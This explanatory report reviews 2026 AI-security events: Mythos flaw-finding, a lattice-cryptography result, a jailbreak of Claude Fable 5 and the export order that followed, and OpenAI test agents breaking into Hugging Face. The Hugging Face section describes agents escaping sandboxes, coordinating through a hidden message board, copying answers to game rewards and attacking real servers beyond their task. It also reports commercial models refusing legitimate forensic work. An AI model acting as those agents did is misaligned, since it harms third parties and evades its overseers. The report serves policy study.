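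For many flaws that were still unrepaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. The string reveals nothing useful about the document, but anyone who later receives the document can confirm that it matches. Publishing the hashes in April committed Anthropic to particular findings that outsiders could check once repairs were available, which would have been foolish if the company were bluffing.

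The total number of flaws is less certain. Bailey's letter cites Anthropic's claim to have identified 23,019 "candidate" flaws in open-source software by 22 May. A candidate may turn out to be harmless, or not to be a flaw at all. AISI's tests did not cover this count, or Anthropic's claim that only the most skilled humans were better than the model. The model's results on expert-level challenges make the claim about humans plausible, but AISI did not give the same tasks to a group of human experts.

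The model was also less exceptional than the coverage suggested. AISI described it as a step up at a time when cyber abilities were already improving quickly. In July Bailey wrote that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind, and pointed to AISI's April evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This supports Anthropic's prediction that others would soon have such a model, which was its reason for hurrying.

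It is harder to judge from what happened next whether the danger was exaggerated. Bailey noted in his letter that people seemed to have used these models mainly for defence so far. That could be because the threat was overstated, or because restricted access kept the models away from criminals. The UK authorities may have exaggerated a little in May, when they wrote that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve. Bailey was more careful in July, writing that success in a simulation does not show that a model can reliably attack a well-defended target, and that the best models could be expensive to run at scale.

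The alarm was probably both good marketing and mostly accurate. Banks could act before settling that question because the first precautions were cheap. AISI recommended regular security updates, strong access controls and thorough record-keeping, all of which also help against human attackers. The case for an expensive measure, such as a stand-in payment system, depends much more on whether AI can defeat good defences, which AISI's April test did not determine.

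### The November encryption finding

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a finding about encryption that alarmed people before they had read it. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers, could break today's most common public-key encryption. Nobody has built one that large. As a precaution, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published "post-quantum" standards in 2024, including ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

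Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems seem to be extremely hard even for quantum computers. The standards' designers used *structured* lattices, which have a repeating algebraic pattern, because the pattern saves space and time. However, an attacker might be able to exploit it. Unstructured lattices lack the pattern and are slower to use.

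Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes its running time. The lattices in question consist of components of size n, and their number depends on a second quantity, the rank k. For a fixed k, the running time grows as

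n^(O(log n))

where O(log n) means at most some constant times the logarithm of n, once n is large. Mathematicians call this quasi-polynomial growth. It is far slower than exponential growth, in which each increase of n by one multiplies the work by a constant.

An attack whose running time grows more slowly can still be slow at the sizes people use. Suppose, for illustration, that an older attack takes 2^n operations and the new one takes n^(20 log₂ n), which equals 2^(20 (log₂ n)²).

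| n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1,280 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,880 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^5,120 |

In this invented example, the new attack is far slower at n = 256 and far faster at n = 65,536. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use n = 256. Their stronger versions raise k instead, and the new attack's running time also increases with k. The finding therefore concerns lattices enlarged by raising n, which the standards do not do.

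The review group estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. 2^1000 has 302 digits, the figure Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. A machine that had performed a trillion operations every second since the Big Bang would have done a number of operations with about 30 digits. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives 2^1000 as the number of quantum bits needed. That is a different quantity, since one machine can perform many operations with the same bits, but the attack is impractical on either reading.

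Ryan (2026) also concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Its three other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

The finding still matters to cryptographers because they had not expected the structure to be this useful to an attacker, and the review group thought improvements to the attack were likely in the near future. Nobody knows whether those improvements will help at n = 256. Anthropic called the result "a limited signal" that someone could later find weaknesses in structured lattices, and reported somewhat less long-term confidence in these lattices.

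### A leak before the evidence

Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Researchers also heard about the work around an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that month. Over the last weekend of November, rumours spread that an AI company could break the encryption that protects the internet. The review group, made up of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, appeared in public on the Sunday without clearly explaining its purpose, and this did not calm people. On Monday evening, Anthropic published the papers and the group published its assessment.

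The two weeks of private review were useful. By the time the public saw the papers, experts had estimated the resources the attack would need and could explain why it was impractical. But the secrecy failed, and people heard the frightening part of the story before they could read that explanation.

The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) quotes Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft. He asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. The criticism is fair, because once the rumours had begun, Anthropic could have announced that no encryption in use was at risk without revealing how the algorithm worked. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency infrastructure company dismissed the finding entirely, with the insult that The Block used as its headline. That is too harsh, since the result changed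 what specialists believe about the foundations of two new standards.

Suspicions of marketing also returned. The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic's AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards* reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.5 percent on the Monday. One day's price cannot show what the company intended, or even that the rumours caused the rise. The suspicion matters less here than it did in April, because anyone with the right training can check a mathematical proof, regardless of its source. To verify the claims about Mythos Preview, AISI needed access to a model that most people could not use.

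For the same reason, Anthropic could publish the encryption work in full. A general release in April would have given attackers a working tool, but criminals can't use the November algorithm without an impossibly large quantum computer. Publishing it also lets other researchers look for errors and improvements.

The responses in the first days were again talk and guidance. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that, hours before the papers came out, two Democratic members of Congress asked for a classified briefing. The review group and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption and to design systems so that one encryption method can quickly replace another.

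Continuing with the existing plan was right, although it can look like a failure to respond. An organisation that postponed the move because of the rumours would have kept its older encryption for longer, and a quantum computer could break that with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. A White House memo from June had already set American agencies deadlines for their most important systems, at the end of 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures. The Bank of England had told financial firms in July to start planning the same change and to be ready to speed it up.

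The review group's most substantial request was that NIST standardise more encryption methods based on different mathematics, even if they are slower. NIST had already chosen one such method, HQC, as a backup. The finding strengthens the case for having several such methods, because a better version of the attack could weaken both ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

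## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within about a day of Amazon researchers reporting a way around Fable's safeguards. The order was binding, whereas financial regulators had spent the spring on meetings and guidance. It covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July. Security experts disputed almost immediately whether the researchers had found anything dangerous.

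### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

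The two sides disagree about whether the government had consented to Fable's release. Anthropic claims that it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company claimed only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and nobody had objected.

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers got past some of the safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the findings. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised them on a call with White House officials about another matter. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction based on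 interviews, reports that the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic replied that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing the export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

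The response thus took about a day, compared with eight weeks between the Mythos Preview announcement and Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days before Lutnick's letter. Amazon's report very probably determined the timing, but the government might have acted against the models even without it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had upset officials by adding about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that would get access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The company was also in a long dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

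Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). If so, Amazon may have brought forward an order that some officials already wanted.

### How an export rule applied inside the United States

Export controls normally stop goods, software or technical knowledge from leaving a country without a licence. American law also covers "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to India. Lutnick's order therefore applied to foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

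Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually sales to specific customers. The letter is one of the few binding instruments an official can use in an afternoon, because it requires no public rule-making and, Kessler said, no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

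*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the Bureau to require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get it.

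The letter stretched export-control law in three ways. First, Lutnick controlled the model itself, whereas an earlier rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered a model's weights. Second, he treated remote use of a model as an export. The Bureau had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting people use software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote use. Third, he required a licence for every country under a regulation concerned with particular countries. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A customer's lawsuit made a similar argument (see the section on courts).

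The letter did not order Anthropic to shut anything down, but the requirement took effect immediately and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could only be sure of excluding every foreign national that evening by cutting off all users.

Lutnick seems to have intended the order to take the models offline. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called him that night after realising that the company would have to do so, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Officials had been asking for that since the morning. Executive Order 14409 gave them no power to recall a model, so they used a law about foreigners instead.

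### Getting the models back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The same official told Axios the company wanted to prove that it had already dealt with the problem, but the NSA and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, judged its first changes inadequate and asked for more.

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, and their foreign employees, to use it. Starting with this group makes sense if the main danger was hostile users getting access, because the government knew who was on the list. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on releasing future models and disclose any malicious use of these two. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls,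 according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

Anthropic also trained a new classifier. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work.

The order also affected other developers. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. In July Kessler told Congress that developers now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. Other developers have a strong reason to follow that process after seeing Anthropic lose its best product for nearly three weeks.

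### Was Amazon's warning right?

Anthropic confirmed Amazon's finding that people could get past some of Fable's safeguards, and had acknowledged at launch that no model was likely to be completely resistant to such bypasses. AISI had also found a bypass within hours when it tested the model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The dispute is over whether Amazon's bypass gave attackers anything they did not already have.

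Anthropic says it did not. The company ran the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

Anthropic says Fable's safeguards blocked something so widely available because it sets its classifiers to refuse some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Someone can get past the safeguards on requests in this margin without reaching the abilities they are meant to restrict. Anthropic says this is what Amazon found.

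Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so its own tests can't settle the question. The best outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who once gave technical advice on an international agreement covering exports of arms and dual-use technology. Anthropic gave her the report and asked her to review it. She concluded that the research demonstrated ordinary defensive work, and told the Washington Examiner that it had uncovered no new flaws in real-world software.

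CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of other security specialists signed an open letter against the controls. They wrote that other models, including freely downloadable ones, could reproduce the results. It is unclear how many signatories had read Amazon's report.

CAISI could have provided a more independent judgement, but the public knows its opinion only through others' accounts. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official who spoke to Axios remembered CAISI rejecting the company's first changes. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap that needs closing.

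The government disclosed very little. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to a Reuters story published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic says that the letter gave no specifics and that officials described their evidence only verbally. In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress asked Lutnick which tests supported the order, whether other models had the same ability and what would persuade him to lift it. They also offered a classified discussion. When another member pressed Kessler in July on whether his Bureau had done its own analysis, he answered that assessment was CAISI's job.

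Concern is still reasonable. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the standard Mythos had set. On this view, the flaws Amazon found matter less than the other abilities the safeguards blocked. If one company got through part of the safeguards within days, a foreign intelligence service with more time might get through the rest. But Amazon's report is not evidence that anyone had done so. Anthropic says that by 30 June no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a bypass that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

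On the public evidence, the finding was accurate but the danger was exaggerated, which makes the case a partial false alarm. Classified evidence could change that conclusion. Amazon may not have been the source of the exaggeration, since Jassy warned Bessent about the whole industry and Lutnick restricted one company's models a day later.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. After the order, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

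It uses four criteria. The scores here are only an illustration, based on public descriptions of Amazon's finding.

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 on Anthropic's tests, perhaps 1 if those tests missed something |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | 1, for several flaws but a narrow kind of task |
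| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | 1, since Moussouris described a good deal of human work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | 0 while trusted researchers keep it confidential, more if others find it independently |

If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0. Otherwise the sum of the four scores sets a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. With a capability gain of 1, Amazon's finding would total 3, which is presumably near the bottom, since capability gain alone can score up to 4. Whether its capability gain is 0 or 1, the finding doesn't look like a reason to withdraw a model worldwide, unless assessors raised the level for a reason outside the four criteria.

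A jailbreak's score depends heavily on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have scored high, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects it. Scoring this way is sensible for deciding what to do about one model, but it is a poor guide to the danger from AI in general and would not capture Jassy's wider worry. If all the leading models improve together, a jailbreak of any one of them may add nothing to what the others offer, even as attackers' tools get better every month.

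Anthropic also has an obvious interest in a rule that gives its own case a 0. CNAS proposes a similar scale, but wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry and assess its severity themselves. Having them do the testing would matter more than the exact criteria, because the dispute over Fable 5 was mostly about who had measured the capability gain.

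### Improvisation and speed

In Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Justin Hendrix called the order improvisation and argued that it would make allies doubt whether they could rely on American AI. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that Commerce acted before classified testing could have begun under the June executive order, which gave the department only a consultative role in designing the tests. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

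The warning also reached the government through an improvised channel. Kraprayoon and colleagues had wanted a coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security to handle reports like Amazon's. Instead, the Bureau's parent, the Commerce Department, acted in June after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telephoned the Treasury. A researcher without Jassy's contacts might have waited weeks for a reply.

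The government's defenders answer that it had no time for a better process. Fable 5 was already public, so anyone who knew the bypass could use it immediately, and Anthropic had refused to withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The law firm Steptoe noted that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, also supported the administration's action.

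The need for speed justifies the first few days of the suspension much better than the following two weeks. A short suspension does fairly little harm and allows time for tests. Once the models were offline, nobody could use the bypass, and the government could have told Anthropic and the public what it would take to restore them. Six days later, members of Congress were still asking for those conditions.

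Anthropic could have made this easier by pausing Fable for the weekend while others checked its claims. That is clearer in hindsight, and officials had given the company little reason to believe them.

### What false alarms cost

One of the order's easily identified victims was Legion, a small company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. Legion claimed in its complaint that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to Thubron in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. A plaintiff has every reason to describe the harm in strong terms, but a start-up built on one model clearly suffers when that model disappears.

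A false alarm can also discourage later warnings. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. If reporting a narrow bypass can shut down a partner's main product, testers may report what they find only to the developer, and developers may let fewer outsiders test their models.

Environmental regulators have argued about false alarms for much longer. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, first published in 2001, examines hazards such as asbestos, which drew its first credible warning in 1898. According to the preface, the costs of prevention are usually tangible, clearly allocated and often short-term, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and come later. People who would pay for prevention therefore have a strong incentive to dismiss a warning.

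*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume, examines the objection that precaution leads governments to regulate minor or nonexistent risks. Their review covered 88 alleged false alarms and found only four clear ones, according to The Nature Institute. Most of the agency's own case studies describe the opposite failure, in which nobody acted on the warnings.

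The 88 cases were all warnings that somebody had already called false alarms, so the figure of four in 88 shows how often that accusation fails, not how often warnings in general are right. It is a reason to be careful with accusations made early by the company subject to the precaution, as happened with Fable 5. However, asbestos takes decades to make people ill, whereas a laboratory can run the same task on several AI models in a few days. So the government did not have to remain uncertain for long about whether Anthropic's comparison was correct.

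The harm from the Fable order also fits the agency's pattern only in part. Anthropic and Legion suffered tangible, immediate harm, as one would expect from the preface. But the precaution also did vague, delayed harm, because security teams use these models to find flaws before criminals do, and nobody can count the flaws they would have repaired in those weeks. If Anthropic's comparison is right, attackers could do the same work with GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 throughout, while defenders who had been using Mythos 5 went without it for at least two weeks.

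## The Hugging Face break-in and the calls to slow development

Ten days after Fable 5 came back online, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. An agent is a model that uses software tools and takes many steps towards a goal on its own. The agents were working on a security test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. In June the Commerce Department had acted on a warning about what people might do with a model. The July break-in had an actual victim, and the public first heard of the danger through an incident alert. Developers then paused some of their most valuable work, and their employees and chief executives asked governments to help slow AI down. By early December Congress had passed no law in response.

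### The signals OpenAI missed

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in most tests, apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. They used a shared software service as a message board, exchanged ways of reaching the internet and eventually divided up the work. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

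OpenAI noticed parts of this activity long before it understood what was happening. The dates below come from OpenAI, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The date when Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from a blog post by Dubach.

| Date in 2026 | Signal or event | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | No known action |
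| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, which staff trace to the message board | Staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service | OpenAI rebuilds the service and restarts its tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects them and cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | It has also told law enforcement |
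| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own network | OpenAI investigates and begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | It notifies Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its involvement publicly | – |

The warning did not reach the leaders who handled the crash in July, even though they and the testers all worked for OpenAI. Another team had seen the message board in May, but these leaders did not know that it existed or why it mattered. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop the tests.

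Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in either. After the crash, OpenAI blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild incidentally erased the agents' message board, but they had a new one by 8 July. The security team had fixed the faults it could see, but to prevent the break-in it also needed to recognise that the agents were cooperating.

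Training may have encouraged the behaviour. Axios reported that some agents received rewards after using unintended methods, such as exploiting a flaw to copy the answer to a task. OpenAI later searched its models' written reasoning and found that attempts to probe their surroundings had become more common during one training run. That trend could have been a warning before July. However, OpenAI found it with monitoring software it had improved using lessons from the break-in, so the earlier software might have missed it.

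The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They kept looking for more information because they had read online that ExploitGym checks how a model reached its answer, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

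The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets that other developers download. Such changes could have spread the damage much further.

Outsiders have reviewed only part of this history. METR and Redwood Research produced a 91-page independent analysis at OpenAI's request, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Those dates cover the attack itself but not the missed signals of May and June or OpenAI's response from 19 July, for which the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI is fairly candid in that account, and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

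### How disclosure affected the response

Hugging Face could not warn OpenAI because it did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI's investigation began separately, with the alert in its own network on 19 July. Hugging Face's announcement probably helped OpenAI recognise the connection a day later, since investigators could compare their records with its description of the attack. Without the announcement, they would probably still have found the agents' activity at Hugging Face, though perhaps not as quickly.

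The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's admission came five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Safeguards on other companies' models also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. A company without such a model ready might have taken days to do the same analysis.

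Australia's government waited much longer for information about an incident involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 10 September it received a report of access that had taken place in June, at least 72 days earlier. However quickly it could respond, it could not investigate the access, warn anyone affected or check whether the same thing was happening elsewhere until it received that report.

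OpenAI's public admission had its clearest effect on a competitor, Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own security tests and found three similar cases it had missed. Because of a configuration error, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had each reached an outside organisation's real systems while apparently treating them as part of the exercise. Anthropic announced this on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. The timing of such a large review is hard to explain without that admission. According to Axios, Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing.

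### What the developers stopped

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The company locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, isolated its sandboxes more thoroughly and used much more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. It also delayed some training, and over the following months OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed other work.

| When, in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped or postponed | For how long |
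|---|---|---|---|
| July or August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| August | OpenAI | Part of its other training | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Some evaluations and training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No end date announced in its November essay |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
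| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

The break-in doesn't account for all of these. OpenAI attributed its August slowdown partly to Astra's cyber abilities. In OpenAI's 30 November essay *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that the September pause was for "safety and security work". They used the past tense, which suggests that at least some of the paused work had resumed.

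UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, because it wanted better security and alignment before it began the next model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving models' capabilities to working on safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

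Outsiders cannot easily verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and nobody will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when the security work is good enough. However, the post also mentions that Anthropic's prospectus for investors, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real, but Anthropic had decided on it at least five weeks before presenting it to the public as an example of caution.

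In June Anthropic reported that the length of task AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. If that trend depended on one company's training, a complete six-week stop would, by a rough calculation, leave the task length lower than it would otherwise have been by a factor of 2^(1.5/4), or about 1.3. The real effect must be smaller, because Anthropic's other research continued and so did its competitors'. Amodei still considers six weeks substantial, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

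Anthropic also kept releasing products. Tech Trenches lists Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though the company held back some newer models from general release. The pause therefore affected future models much more than current sales.

Anthropic adopted another restriction that could matter more if it became permanent. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research into making future models more capable. This is meant to prevent AI from speeding up its own development before people have examined it. Safety and security research is exempt, but Anthropic decides what qualifies, and a technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable.

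### Investigations without a ruling

Government investigations took longer to begin. In the week of 26 August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. Inquiries also began in the US Senate and at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, and there was a hearing in Australia.

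By early December, the American inquiries had led to little that counts as an institutional response. In a 2 December column, *AI leaders beg*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) summed up the eleven weeks since Amodei first called for a slowdown as "no new laws, no real enforcement". Inquiries often take longer than that, and these may still uncover important facts. Documents about why staff let the test continue in June, for instance, would fill the largest gap in the outside review.

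The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 within about a day, but more than four months after OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, federal officials were still asking questions. That contrast is still odd, though part of the explanation is that OpenAI had already locked away the model and stopped the tests, so an emergency order would have achieved less. Anthropic, by contrast, had refused to withdraw Fable. The export law used against Fable would also be much less suited to a test that went wrong inside an American company.

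### Had the appeals been planned already?

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of leading developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts over 1,000 signatories. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter that there were about 1,337, including senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not demand an immediate slowdown.

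The organisers probably had the idea for the letter before 21 July, though it is unclear when drafting began. The letter is mainly about automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, whereas the break-in was a failure to contain agents during a test. Seven days would also be a short time to collect more than 1,000 signatures from competing companies. However, Clark introduced the letter with the line "After the warning shots come the pleas", which suggests that the break-in prompted it. News of the break-in then changed how people received the letter. The blogger thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as they learned how long the agents had been communicating unnoticed.

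Anthropic had already raised the subject in June, when its *When AI builds itself* warned that AI capable of designing its own successor could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post of 6 June (yohasebe, 2026), reports that the company would support a coordinated international pause under certain conditions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a long essay published that month, Amodei compared politicians trying to deal with AI to a slow-moving tree that needs a full day to say hello.

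Amodei (2026) took a firmer position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, writing that developers "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the other was the break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

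The break-in was therefore one reason Amodei strengthened his demand, but it did not start his campaign. His first reason alone might have led him to write an essay calling for a slowdown, though probably a less urgent one. The break-in gave him an example that readers could understand without knowing how companies train models.

OpenAI's central idea is older still. In May 2023, its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. It used "superintelligence" for future systems dramatically more capable than even human-level AI. Altman and Brockman returned to the idea in their November essay, after a pause that their competitors had not joined.

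### From voluntary steps to proposed laws

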